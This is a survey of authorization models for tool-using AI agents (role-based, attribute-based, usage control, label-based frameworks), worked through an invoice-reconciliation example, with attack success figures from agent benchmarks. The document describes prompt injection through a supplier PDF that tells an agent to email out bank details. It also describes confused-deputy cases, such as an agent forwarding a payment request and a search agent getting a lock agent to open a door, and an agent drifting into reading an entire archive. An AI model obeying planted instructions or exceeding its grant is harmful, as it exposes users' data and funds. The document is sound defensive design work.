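# Role-based, attribute-based, relationship-based and just-in-time authorization for AI agents whose tasks change

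## What an authorization decision is, and why an agent's needs change

Authorization determines which actions a person or program may perform on which resources. In ordinary business software, an administrator writes the rules in advance, and the software checks each request against them. Writing rules in advance is harder for an AI agent, which is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools in a loop. It might search a mailbox, read the result, open a file, and choose its next call based on what it just read. The user states the goal in a sentence or two and nobody lists the calls beforehand, so whoever sets the permissions must do so without knowing which calls the agent will make.

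Parts of this problem are old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that fixed access rules are relatively easy to design, and that the complexity comes when authorizations change during use and running programs request the changes. In one of their examples, an owner withdraws access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting them off at once may ruin their work. More recently, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, asked for comments on a possible project on identity and authorization for AI agents. Its follow-up post, drawing on the replies, described many of the difficulties as ones that have troubled identity management for decades.

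A newer problem with agents is that there is no fixed program to inspect. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., 2025) contrasts agents with phone apps. An Android developer builds an app for a set of known tasks, picks its permissions from a list and presents them to the user at installation. An analyst can then read the code to check whether the app needs those permissions. With an agent, the analyst has only a natural-language request, which can change.

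### The invoice example

Dana, who works in finance, asks an agent to reconcile the March supplier invoices and send the auditor a summary. To reconcile them, the agent compares them with the company's ledger and explains any differences. The job takes forty minutes.

| Minutes | What the agent does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Reads the March invoices | Read access to the invoices and the ledger |
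| 10–20 | Follows a price mismatch to a supplier's contract | Read access to one contract held by the legal department |
| 20–30 | Tries to correct a ledger entry | Write access to that entry |
| 30–40 | Emails the summary | Permission to send it to the auditor |

Two things go wrong. In the first ten minutes, the agent reads one supplier's PDF that contains an instruction to send bank details to an outside address. At minute 25, Dana's manager withdraws the approval for ledger changes while the correction is under way.

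No single set of permissions fits all forty minutes. Permissions that cover only the first ten minutes stop the job when the agent reaches the contract, but granting everything the job needs from the start lets the agent write to the ledger and send email when it opens the hostile PDF.

### One tool call, from proposal to service

At minute 12 the agent tries to open the contract. The model produces a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, in effect "read contract 118". At this point the request is only text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the model proposes a call and something outside the model has to decide whether the call goes ahead.

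The request arrives at an enforcement point, the component that blocks or passes the action. Here it is a gateway in front of the legal department's document store. The gateway first has to authenticate the caller by establishing that the request comes from the agent Dana started. Authorization then determines whether that agent may read this contract for Dana now. A request made with a stolen or misused credential can pass authentication, and so can a request from a legitimate agent acting outside its task.

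The gateway sends a query to a decision point, the component that decides whether to allow the call. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a finished OpenID specification, defines the format of this exchange. The query must name a subject, an action and a resource, and it may add a context. In Dana's case, the subject is the agent, the action is "read", the resource is contract 118, and the context might include the time and the task. The reply is true or false, sometimes with a reason or a demand for a stronger login. If the reply is false, the gateway must block the call. If it is true, the gateway forwards the call, the store returns the contract, and the contract's text is added to everything else the model has read.

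The whole procedure repeats each time the agent proposes another call. Saltzer and Schroeder called this practice of checking every access to every object complete mediation. They were wary of systems that save time by reusing earlier decisions, because someone may have changed the authority in the meantime.

Surapani and colleagues compare six placements for the enforcement point, from a guard next to the model to a check inside the service itself, and find the same trade-off throughout. A guard close to the model has access to the task and recent history, but a call that takes another route can bypass it. A check at the service is hard to bypass, but it often has little information besides a valid credential.

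Gazitt and colleagues leave open how the decision point reaches its answer, which is what access control models specify. Role-based access control (RBAC) attaches permissions to roles, and the agent gets them by holding a role such as "invoice clerk". Attribute-based access control (ABAC), roughly as NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations* defines it, computes each decision from facts about the requester, the resource, the action and the surroundings. Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) allows access when a permitted chain of recorded links connects the requester to the resource, for instance from Dana to a supplier's account to that supplier's contract. Just-in-time access issues a permission when it is needed and removes it after a short time or a single use.

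### Permissions, grants and least privilege

A permission is a rule that allows one kind of action on one resource or class of resources, such as reading the March invoices. A grant is the authority an agent receives for a task, under stated conditions and limits. Zhou and Zhang (November 2026) add in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that a grant passes on part of the user's authority and stays within the organisation's policy, so a user cannot give an agent access the user lacks. They use "approval" for an explicit confirmation, by the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. A session is one continuous run of an agent on behalf of a user, and permissions may change during it.

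All of these have to meet the standard of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the harm a program can do when it fails. For an agent, "job" is ambiguous. If it means Dana's whole request, the agent may hold write access to the ledger from the first minute, because it will probably need it at minute 20, but if it means the current step, the agent may not hold that access until a step needs it. The first reading gives the agent standing permissions, which it holds whether or not the current step needs them. Surapani and colleagues consider standing permissions a poor match for agents, which cannot know in advance which tool or file a task will require.

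Narrowing an agent's permissions can also stop its work if it withholds one the task needs. This is called an under-grant, whereas an over-grant gives the agent a permission the task does not need. Christodorescu and colleagues show how quickly narrowly chosen permissions go out of date. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on one numbered issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Least privilege then means access to that issue's page, write access to the comment box, and nothing else. Next, the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The system could wipe the agent's memory and work out new permissions, which is secure but discards what the agent has learned. If the system keeps the memory, it has to revise the permissions while the memory still contains text from strangers.

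### Three difficulties that agents add

Zhou and Zhang argue that the problem arises because an agent builds its plan as it runs, from text that mixes instructions with tool output. They identify three difficulties.

When the user delegates authority, the plan is incomplete. At minute 0, neither Dana nor the agent knows that the contract matters, and they learn this only from the mismatch. The initial grant therefore has to leave room for useful discovery while limiting what the agent may do afterward. The permissions needed also depend on how the agent does the task. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant can prepare a report by processing approved records locally or by sending a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan, but the task does not need them because the assistant can prepare the report locally.

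Information that an agent finds during a task can influence a decision without authorizing it. Zhou and Zhang imagine a grant that lets an agent write to a partner's authorized contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, and a retrieved document contains a request to copy in Bob. Both are relevant to the task, but the directory entry is only evidence for a choice that the grant already allows. Copying in Bob would add a new recipient, which only someone entitled to widen the grant can approve. Dana's agent faces the same situation when it takes the auditor's address from the company directory and finds another address in a supplier's PDF. Telling the two kinds of information apart requires a record of provenance, which shows where each piece came from and who could have altered it.

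Finally, an action's effects can arrive late. If an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, the second may continue after the first has changed its plan. A stored copy of a document can remain after the permission to read it has ended, and a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. If Dana's agent submits its correction at minute 24 and the ledger posts it at minute 26, the check at minute 24 was correct, but the change still takes effect after the manager's withdrawal.

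### Legitimate and induced task drift

Task drift is any departure of the agent's current work from the task as first given. *Get my drift?* (2024) used the term more narrowly, for attacks. It compared a model's internal activations after processing the user's task alone with those after processing the full input, which sometimes contained a planted second task. The wider sense is more useful for authorization because much drift is a normal part of doing the job. Drift is legitimate when the work requires it, as with the detour to the contract. If an attacker's text causes the drift, it is induced, as when the agent starts to collect bank details because of instructions in a PDF.

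A system that forbade all drift would be safe but nearly useless. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents are supposed to pick up new instructions as they work, for example from tool documentation, and that users value not having to specify everything. They distinguish desirable adjustments from attacks by the provenance of the input that triggered the change and by its scope.

In the invoice example, provenance alone is not enough to decide what the agent may do. The price mismatch that sends the agent to the contract and the request for bank details both come from text an outsider wrote in a supplier's invoice. The resulting actions differ in scope, because reading one contract to explain a price difference is part of reconciling and sending bank details to a stranger is not. A supplier who understood this might misstate a price instead of asking for bank details, to steer the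 agent toward a document it would otherwise have left alone.

Some drift fits neither description. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "goal drift" for cases in which a temporary subgoal displaces the overall goal, with no attacker involved. For example, Dana's agent might find one odd clause and go on to read every contract in the archive. Users also change tasks themselves. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built dialogues in which the user revises the task before the agent acts, and found that withdrawn instructions kept affecting the result. Across 627 cases, the mean task score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the dialogues held more superseded and withdrawn material. In a separate test, keeping an explicit list of the requirements still in force raised the score from 0.367 to 0.467. These scores measure task success and don't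 directly measure access violations, but they suggest that an agent's own sense of what its user currently wants is a weak basis for deciding what it may do.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent will treat it as an instruction. The supplier's PDF invoice is a clear example, because the supplier has no account on Dana's systems and communicates with the agent only through that invoice.

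Security engineers knew this pattern long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The operators had given the compiler a licence to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics, but the billing records were in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. Hardy attributes this to the compiler drawing authority from both its own licence and the user who ran it, with no way to mark which one it was using for which file. A confused deputy is a program tricked in this way into using its authority for someone else.

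Surapani and colleagues apply the pattern to an agent in a hypothetical case very close to Dana's. A user lets an agent summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment, and the agent forwards the request to a finance agent without passing on its own read-only restriction. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. Every identity check succeeds, and the payment service cannot detect that a stranger's email triggered the call.

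How far this weakness can be fixed is debatable. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable". The model predicts the next token from all the text before it and has no built-in boundary between data and instructions. Training and filters make a successful attack less likely but can't rule it out, so it is better to limit what a deceived agent can do. David C finds attractive the rule that a model processing text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. Applied strictly, this rule would protect the bank details, but it would also stop Dana's job within the first ten minutes, because a supplier isn't allowed to open the ledger.

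Less drastic limits apply to individual calls. If the agent is permitted only to send the summary to the auditor, a message to the address in the PDF fails, whether or not anyone recognises the text as an attack. A general permission to send email would let the message through. Zhou and Zhang warn that a narrow permission can accidentally become a broad one when a system records the approved recipient and content correctly but issues a credential that includes neither.

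### Three tests

The invoice example provides three tests for any access control model. When the task drifts at minute 12, the model should grant read access to one contract. Refusing that access is an under-grant, and opening the whole legal archive is an over-grant. The model also should not grant further access when the drift comes from the PDF.

Time limits test whether a permission ends when the reason for it does. The agent no longer needs the contract once it has explained the mismatch, and at minute 25 it should lose permission to change the ledger.

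Testing a model against falsified facts means checking what happens when the inputs to a decision are wrong. Each model relies on information that a person or program has recorded or reported, whether a role assignment, an attribute, a link between two records or a stated need. An attacker who can alter that information may not need to attack the rule. Gazitt and colleagues note that many decision points keep no records of their own and rely on the enforcement point to send every relevant attribute with the query. If one of those attributes is the purpose of the call, and the agent reports it, a PDF that has misled the agent can also supply the purpose used in the decision.

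## Role-based access: permissions attached to a job

RBAC attaches permissions to roles, so a new invoice clerk receives all of the role's permissions in one step and loses them in one step on leaving. Multi-user computer systems used the idea from the 1970s, but twenty years later vendors and researchers still meant different things by it. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) formally defined it. Sandhu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2000) merged the competing versions into one model with four cumulative levels. Flat RBAC has only users, roles and permissions. Hierarchical RBAC adds inheritance between roles, constrained RBAC adds separation of duty, and symmetric RBAC adds the ability to look up which roles carry a given permission. According to NIST, this model became the basis of an American national standard in 2004.

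### The formal rule

The 1996 model has four sets: users U, roles R, permissions P and sessions S. The user assignment, UA ⊆ U × R, records which users hold which roles, and the permission assignment, PA ⊆ P × R, records which permissions each role carries. Both relations are many-to-many, so Dana can hold several roles and several roles can carry the same permission.

Each session s belongs to one user, user(s), for as long as it lasts. It also has a set of active roles, roles(s), which can change along the way. Two conditions govern every request:

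- An active role must be one that the user holds: if r ∈ roles(s), then (user(s), r) ∈ UA.
- The session may use permission p only if some active role carries it: (p, r) ∈ PA for at least one r ∈ roles(s).

A session therefore has every permission attached to any of its active roles. When Dana's agent asks to read a March invoice, the decision point finds that the session's active roles include "invoice clerk", which has permission to read invoices, and allows the call without considering the agent's task.

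Sandhu and colleagues treated a user as a human being, but noted that the concept could extend to intelligent autonomous agents. When an agent works on Dana's behalf, either Dana or the agent could be the user of the session. If Dana is the user, the agent can draw on every role Dana holds. If the agent is the user, the administrator can give it fewer roles than Dana has, but the two conditions don't keep it within Dana's own authority. To enforce both limits, a system has to check both sets of roles.

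### Hierarchies and separation of duty

A role hierarchy is a partial order on roles that saves administrators from listing shared permissions separately for each role. If "finance manager" is senior to "invoice clerk", the manager role inherits all the clerk's permissions, and any role above the manager inherits them too. Someone who holds the senior role may open a session with only the junior one active, so a finance manager could start an agent with only the clerk's permissions.

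Separation of duty stops one person from completing a sensitive transaction alone. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines it with a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and n is at least 2. Under static separation, no user may hold n or more roles from the set. The pair ({billing clerk, accounts receivable clerk}, 2) bars anyone from holding both roles, and a company could also forbid holding three of its four purchasing roles. Dynamic separation uses the same kind of pair to limit which roles a user can have active at the same time. For example, a person may hold both "cashier" and "cashier supervisor" but must deactivate the first before activating the second, so they cannot approve corrections to a cash drawer while still working from it.

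In Dana's company, one role might allow users to draft ledger corrections and another to post them, with a rule that no user holds both. Sandhu and colleagues warned that such rules fail when one person has two user identifiers. Agents make it easy to create this situation by accident. If Dana holds the posting role and Dana's agent holds the drafting role under its own identifier, the software counts two users, even though one person's request led to both steps.

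### Following a task by switching roles

RBAC is less static than its reputation suggests, because active roles can change during a session. Sandhu and colleagues expected users to activate a powerful role only when needed. Ferraiolo and colleagues connect this practice with "timely revocation of trust", meaning that permissions should not outlast the duty that requires them.

Dana's agent could begin with only an "invoice reader" role active, so it would have no permission to write to the ledger or send email when it opened the hostile PDF in the first ten minutes. At minute 20 the session would add "ledger editor", and at minute 30 it would drop that role and activate "report sender". Extensions of the model can also switch roles on and off at set times.

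How much protection role activation provides depends on who controls it. In the base model, the user decides which roles are active. If the agent inherits that discretion, instructions in a PDF that can get it to send bank details can also get it to activate "report sender" first. Activation then guards against mistakes but does little against an attacker. If a component outside the agent switches the roles, it has to detect when the task has changed, and RBAC provides no way to do that. Sandhu and colleagues explicitly left control of sequences of operations out of scope, such as the steps a purchase requisition must pass through before it becomes an order. They expected other controls, built on top of RBAC, to handle the order of steps.

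Role switching is also limited to roles the user already holds. If none of them includes contracts, switching cannot give the agent access to the legal department's contract at minute 12.

### Why roles multiply or grow

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes a fictional software company whose agents can receive 15 permissions, such as reading a database, reading uploaded files or sending email outside the company. A task may need any combination of them, so there are 2^15 = 32,768 possible sets. Most of these sets fit no sensible task, but the number doubles with every permission added, and a company that wanted a role to fit each kind of task exactly would soon have many roles.

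Fifteen roles with one permission each are enough to produce all 32,768 sets of permissions, provided that something activates the right roles. But each role is then just another name for a permission, and someone has to choose the permissions for each task, which is the work that roles were meant to save. In practice, administrators define a modest number of roles and give each one enough permissions for a whole job.

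*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes a company with six departments. Each department has a role ceiling, the largest set of permissions that an agent there can ever receive. Noyan weights each of the fifteen permissions from 1 to 3 by risk, for a total of 31. The Engineering ceiling scores 26, Finance 19 and Legal 16. An Engineering agent needs only one permission to summarise a page of the internal wiki, but its ceiling allows twelve more.

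When administrators split roles to avoid such over-grants, they run into role explosion, where there are too many roles to manage. Hlushchenko and Dudykevych, in *Exploratory survey of access control paradigms and policy management engines*, list this among RBAC's main practical problems, along with the work of creating, changing and deleting roles where needs shift quickly. According to Sandhu and colleagues, large systems already had hundreds or thousands of roles in 1996, and those roles served people whose jobs rarely changed.

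Fifteen is also a low count, because it covers kinds of action but not which record the agent acts on. A separate role for every supplier's contract would be impractical. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a table, fixed at deployment, that lists which roles may call which tools, and a second check that filters the data by the agent's place in the organisation. For example, an agent with the "store manager" role at Store A can search support tickets but receives only Store A's tickets. This removes the need for a role per store, but it does not help Dana's agent, because contract 118 belongs to another department and is relevant only because of the price mismatch.

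### The finance role meets the contract

Suppose Dana's agent runs with a single finance role that lets it read invoices and the ledger, write ledger entries and send email to outside addresses. At minute 12 it requests contract 118. The finance role does not include permission to read it, so the gateway blocks the call and the job stops before the agent has explained the mismatch.

Dana complains, and an administrator has to change one of the two relations. The quickest fix is to add "read legal contracts" to the finance role, which takes one new entry in PA. The agent can now finish, and so can the next agent that meets the same obstacle. But every later finance agent also starts with access to the legal archive, even one that only sorts receipts, and so does every person who holds the role or a role senior to it. Removing the permission is harder than adding it, because the administrator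 must first check that no other finance work has come to rely on it. If administrators add permissions each time a task is blocked and seldom remove them, the role ends up permanently granting more access than its holders need.

The administrator could instead give only this agent a second role, "contract reader", by adding an entry to UA. The other finance agents would get no extra access, but this agent could read the whole archive until somebody removed the entry. A new role limited to contract 118 would grant exactly the access needed, but nobody would need that role once the agent had explained the mismatch.

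Something similar happened while Noyan was building the fictional company. A language model wrote 600 tasks from the company's written policy, and a second pass labelled each task with the permissions it needed. In the first complete run, 46 instances needed a permission outside the department's ceiling. Noyan revised the policy and the tasks together until 3 remained, and presents this as a useful way to find gaps in a policy. The method is useful, since some of the ceilings may have been too small for the work. But when a revision adds a permission to a ceiling, every task in the department gains it, and counting blocked tasks does not measure that extra access. The count of 46 probably also understates the problem for agents like Dana's, because Noyan assumes that tasks do not gradually grow in scope.

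The manager's withdrawal of ledger writing at minute 25 is also hard to carry out with a single finance role. Removing the permission from the role would stop every finance agent in the company from writing to the ledger, while taking the role away from Dana's agent would also end its access to the invoices. With a separate "ledger editor" role, the manager could withdraw ledger writing from that agent's session alone. Smaller roles make withdrawal more precise, but they also mean more roles to maintain.

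### The case for roles

But roles are easy to review. To learn who can post to the ledger, an auditor finds the roles that carry that permission and the users who hold them. Sandhu and colleagues thought a genuine role system should make it about as easy to determine a role's permissions as its members, and noted that many products advertised as role-based did not. In the 2001 proposal, Ferraiolo and colleagues required every product to list a role's users and a user's roles, but left the review of permissions optional because many well-accepted systems did not offer it. A company that chooses roles because they are easy to review should check that its software supports permission review.

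Roles also change slowly. A NIST study of 28 organisations, cited by Sandhu and colleagues, found that the permissions attached to a role changed less often than the people who held the role. Roles are therefore a poor match for an agent whose needs change within the hour, but they give reviewers something stable to inspect. For this reason, *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends using roles to set a pre-approved, auditable outer limit on an agent's permissions, with narrower checks inside it.

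The strongest argument for roles is that a role check uses nothing the agent reads. Noyan's ceiling is a fixed lookup from department to permissions, with no language model involved. The lookup returns the same permissions before and after the agent reads the supplier's PDF, however persuasive the text is. An attacker would have to alter the role records to change the result, which a supplier who can only send invoices cannot do.

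This protection only blocks actions outside the role. In Noyan's company, the Finance ceiling includes reading databases, reading uploaded files and sending external email, because finance staff correspond with auditors and vendors. Those permissions are enough for the attack on Dana's agent, which opens the PDF, looks up the bank details and emails them out. Every role check correctly returns "allow".

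### Agents provisioned like employees

Noyan writes that many companies set up an agent as they would an employee's computer, with fixed credentials that cover everything the role might need. For people this was a compromise, since nobody could work out new permissions for each task. It is more dangerous with agents, because an agent may use any permission it holds if a planted instruction tells it to, whereas a clerk with access to the legal archive will mostly ignore it. In Noyan's test, limiting each agent to its role's permissions alone removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted exposure, compared with giving every agent all fifteen permissions.

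An agent's role does not have to copy a human one. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports a production system that treats human operators and AI agents as different kinds of actor. Agents can only read the core platform and can never connect directly to a device, whereas operators can write to the platform after a temporary elevation of their rights and can connect directly to a device in an emergency. Each tool also has its own role check. Narrower roles for agents are a clear improvement on copied human ones, but most refusals during the deployment came from checks on the parameters of a call, which caught overly broad requests at a level of detail that roles do not cover.

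Somebody still has to decide what an agent's role should contain. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) derives roles from a written description of the work. The designer groups the processes, gives each group a role with access to the data its processes use, and splits any role that can access data its processes do not need. The roles can only be as complete as the description. If nobody wrote down that reconciling an invoice can involve a contract, the derived role will not include access to contracts.

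*PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed test of role design for agents. Role mining, an older technique, relies on patterns in records of who holds or uses which permissions. A new agent has no such records, and frequent use does not prove that a tool is necessary. Luo and colleagues therefore ran agents in a resettable simulated environment, took tools away, and checked whether the task still succeeded. They define a tool's necessity as the probability of success with the tool minus the probability without it, holding the other tools fixed.

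One of their cases shows why this differs from counting calls. An operations assistant with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. It searched the logs with a command-line terminal in 31% of its runs with full access, so a frequency count would have kept the terminal. When the researchers removed the terminal, the agent read copies of the logs in cloud storage and succeeded about as often. When they instead removed the tool for reading cloud storage, the success rate fell from 93% to 5%.

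They used such trials to train a model to predict whether a given set of tools would be enough. They also grouped tasks into roles, and stopped adding roles when more brought little benefit. They tested the result on 325 tasks and 160 tools from three public benchmarks, averaging over four language models. In the table, "attacker's reach" is the share of all high-risk tools that an attacker could reach from the worst starting point within a role.

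| Method | Roles | Tools per role | Tasks completed | Attacker's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 1 | 45.7 | 79.4% | 100% |
| Classical role mining | 18.3 | 21.4 | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| Role mining that tolerates noisy records | 15.6 | 19.0 | 67.8% | 61.7% |
| PRISM | 6.7 | 9.9 | 78.2% | 15.9% |

Classical mining dropped tools that were necessary but rarely used, and kept risky ones that agents called often. PRISM's roles were fewer and smaller, and the drop in completed tasks compared with full access was not statistically significant. In 486 prompt injection cases from one of the benchmarks, agents carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of cases with full access and 6.1% with PRISM's roles. Most of the remaining failures were in tasks that needed write permission, so no role could have prevented them without blocking the task.

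These numbers weaken the claim that roles must either grow in number or accumulate excess permissions, at least when the mix of tasks is known and stable. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes such a mix. When a sizeable share of the tasks are of new kinds, success falls and the system asks the user to confirm extra permissions more often, until someone derives the roles again. The system also assigns a role from the task description before the agent makes its first call, and Dana's description does not mention a contract.

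## Attribute-based access: permissions computed from facts

ABAC doesn't require anyone to list in advance what Dana's agent will use, because the system applies a rule to the facts at minute 12 to decide whether the agent can access contract 118.

### The decision function

The usual definition comes from Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, which NIST published for US federal agencies. An attribute is a name with a value, such as "department = finance". The decision is a function of four inputs:

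decision = f(subject's attributes, object's attributes, operation, environment conditions)

The object is the resource. Environment conditions are facts that belong to neither subject nor object, such as the current threat level. The function f is the policy, a set of rules written in advance.

In this definition the operation has no attributes of its own. Hu and colleagues reason that the only possible one would be "operation = read", which is redundant. The definition works for reading a file, but a call that sends an email also has a recipient, a text and perhaps attachments. Surapani and colleagues let a rule evaluate the action's attributes too. They describe a tool call by seven items: the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, the target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the time and session, and the evidence of provenance.

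RBAC is a special case of ABAC in which the rule evaluates a single attribute, the role. With more attributes, a decision can change when a fact changes, even if the rule stays the same. New users don't need new rules either. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a hospital lets every nurse practitioner in cardiology view the records of heart patients, and a new one gains access through the attributes assigned at hiring. This is convenient for agents because a company may start one for a single task and shut it down an hour later.

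### The invoice task as a policy

A rule for Dana's agent might read:

```
Permit an agent to read a contract if
    the task's purpose is "reconciliation", and
    the contract's supplier is on the task's list of invoice suppliers.
Otherwise deny.
```

Suppose the gateway adds a supplier to the list whenever the agent opens one of that supplier's invoices. At minute 0 the list is empty, so a request for contract 118 fails. By minute 10 the agent has opened all the March invoices, including one from the supplier in contract 118, and the same request succeeds without anyone having edited a role or a rule. The agent still can't open contracts with suppliers who sent no March invoice.

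The rule still allows somewhat more access than the task needs. If forty suppliers sent invoices in March, the agent may read forty contracts to explain one mismatch. A third condition could require that the supplier's invoice differ from the ledger. A separate program would then have to compare the two and record the differences, because the condition offers little protection if the agent itself reports the mismatch.

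### One evaluation, step by step

XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, is a standard language for writing such policies. OASIS, the consortium that publishes it, also describes how a system should evaluate a request. The steps below follow version 3.0; OASIS has since drafted a version 4.0. At minute 12, the request for contract 118 goes through these steps:

1. The gateway passes the agent's request to a component called the context handler, with any attributes it already has.
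2. The context handler converts the request into a standard format and sends it to the decision point, where administrators have already loaded the policy.
3. The decision point finds that it needs the task's purpose, the list of suppliers and the contract's supplier, and requests them from the context handler.
4. The context handler fetches them from policy information points, which are sources of attributes. Here these are the task record and the legal department's contract database.
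5. The decision point evaluates the rule and returns "Permit".
6. The gateway lets the call through.

The reply can include obligations, which are actions the gateway must perform along with the decision, such as notifying the legal department. If the gateway cannot carry out an obligation, it must not allow access.

A request may also have several subjects acting in different capacities. OASIS gives the example of a large payment that more than one person has to approve. In the invoice task, a rule could check Dana's attributes as well as the agent's, so that the agent couldn't exceed Dana's authority.

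### Missing attributes and conflicting rules

A rule returns its effect, "Permit" or "Deny", if its conditions hold. It returns "NotApplicable" if they do not, and "Indeterminate" if an error occurs.

A missing fact can keep a deny rule from applying. Suppose the legal department adds a rule that denies agents any contract marked "in dispute", but nobody has filled in that field for contract 118. By default, XACML treats the missing attribute as an empty collection, which doesn't match "in dispute", so the deny rule does not apply and the first rule permits access to the contract. The author of the deny rule can prevent this by declaring that the attribute must be present, so that its absence produces an error. The default is harmless in a permit rule, because a task with no recorded purpose fails the condition.

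Whether an error blocks the call depends on the type of enforcement point. OASIS defines a deny-biased type, which blocks the call unless the decision is a clear "Permit", and a permit-biased type, which allows the call unless the decision is a clear "Deny". The standard also defines a basic type but leaves its behaviour after an error undefined. The deny-biased type is the sensible choice for agents because they make requests that no policy author foresaw.

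Rules can also conflict. Suppose the finance department's policy permits access to contract 118 and the legal department's policy denies it. The result depends on the combining algorithm that the policy author has selected:

| Combining algorithm | Result |
|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny |
| Permit-overrides | Permit |
| First-applicable | The result of whichever policy is listed first |
| Only-one-applicable | Indeterminate, because both policies apply |

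Hu and colleagues generally recommend the most restrictive policy for resources that several organisations share. Deny-overrides has that effect, but it also lets any one department stop Dana's job.

### Who sets the purpose

Access to contract 118 now depends partly on the purpose in the task record, "reconciliation". The application could store that purpose when Dana starts the task, a model could infer it from her request, or the agent could send it with every call. The last option lets a misled agent choose its own purpose.

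Hu and colleagues wrote in 2014 that a person should not be able to change their own clearance, and that a requester must not be able to alter an object's attributes to get a different decision. They list a subject's current task among the possible attributes, but add that organisations need processes to assure the quality of such data.

XACML lets policy authors name the issuer that an attribute must come from. If the policy names the company's task system, a purpose supplied by the agent does not match. If it names no issuer, XACML accepts any value with the right name and type, whoever supplied it.

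Explaining a refusal has risks too. XACML allows the decision point to report which attribute was missing, or to withhold this for security reasons. The explanation could help an honest agent find the proper route to a contract, but it could also help a misled agent work out which fact to claim next. Hu and colleagues note that some settings call for hiding which rules apply, while in others people who are refused access need a way to correct the cause.

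Even a reliable purpose describes only the task, not the reason for a particular call. If an instruction in the supplier's PDF prompted the agent to open contract 118, the purpose would still be reconciliation and the supplier would still be on the list. The rule would therefore permit the read, just as it does when the price mismatch prompts it. The company still needs to limit who may receive the email to keep the bank details from being sent outside.

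### Attributes that change through use

In the evaluation above, the system decides once, before access begins. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, by Park and Sandhu, extends access control to the period after that decision. ABC stands for authorizations, obligations and conditions. The model adds continuity, meaning that checks continue during access, and mutability, meaning that using a resource can change the attributes on which later decisions depend. In a prepaid film service, for example, the customer's credit falls during viewing, and access ends when it reaches zero.

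A similar allowance could limit Dana's agent to three contracts per task. Each read would reduce the allowance by one, and the gateway would refuse a fourth contract even if its supplier were on the list. This would limit how much the agent could read if it started going through the whole archive.

Mutable attributes can also widen access. The supplier list is one example, because every invoice the agent opens makes another contract available. Anyone who can get the agent to open more invoices can therefore give it access to more contracts, at least until the allowance runs out.

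If the manager withdraws approval for ledger changes at minute 25, ordinary ABAC blocks the agent's next write because the approval attribute has changed. But a correction that began at minute 24 has already passed its check and may run to completion. Usage control would keep checking the approval during the correction and stop it once the approval was withdrawn.

According to *Specifying a Usage Control System*, the XACML standard sufficiently specifies how attribute-based policies behave, but continuous authorization with changing attributes adds significant complexity. Concurrency is one difficulty. If the agent has one contract left in its allowance and sends two requests at once, both may pass the check before either reduces the count. To prevent this, the system has to check and reduce the allowance in a single step.

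### Labels on tools, agents and databases

Most of the attributes so far describe one task. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead attach fixed labels to the components of an agent system. They describe their framework, SEAgent, as mandatory access control, which means the system enforces its rules whatever the programs under it try to do.

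| Component | Labels |
|---|---|
| Tool | Target: local, external or physical |
| | Action: read, write or execute |
| | Sensitivity: low, moderate or high |
| | Integrity of its output: trusted or unfiltered |
| | Privacy of its output: general or personal |
| Agent | Integrity |
| Document database | Integrity and privacy |

SEAgent also keeps a graph of where information has flowed since the user's latest message. If a tool returns text to an agent and the agent then calls a second tool, the graph contains a path from the first tool to the second. Each rule specifies a kind of path, the labels along it, and whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. SEAgent checks more specific rules first and applies the first match. If no rule matches, the call goes ahead, whereas a deny-biased enforcement point would block it.

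SEAgent's main rule against prompt injection blocks a write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity if the path to it starts at an external tool with unfiltered output. A second rule blocks email after a tool has returned highly sensitive personal data. Two more rules block access to any tool above low sensitivity if the path to it comes from an unfiltered database or an unverified agent. The rule for agents also covers confused deputy attacks. In one test case, an unverified search agent told a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door. SEAgent blocked the call because the graph contained a path from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool.

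Ji and colleagues tested the rules on two sets of simulated attacks, InjecAgent with 80 tools and AgentDojo with 74, and no attack succeeded on either. On AgentDojo, 39.1% of attacks succeeded against an agent without defences and 0.8% against IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each tool in its own compartment. But between 43% and 55% of attacks succeeded against IsolateGPT when they came through a poisoned database that its central planner used.

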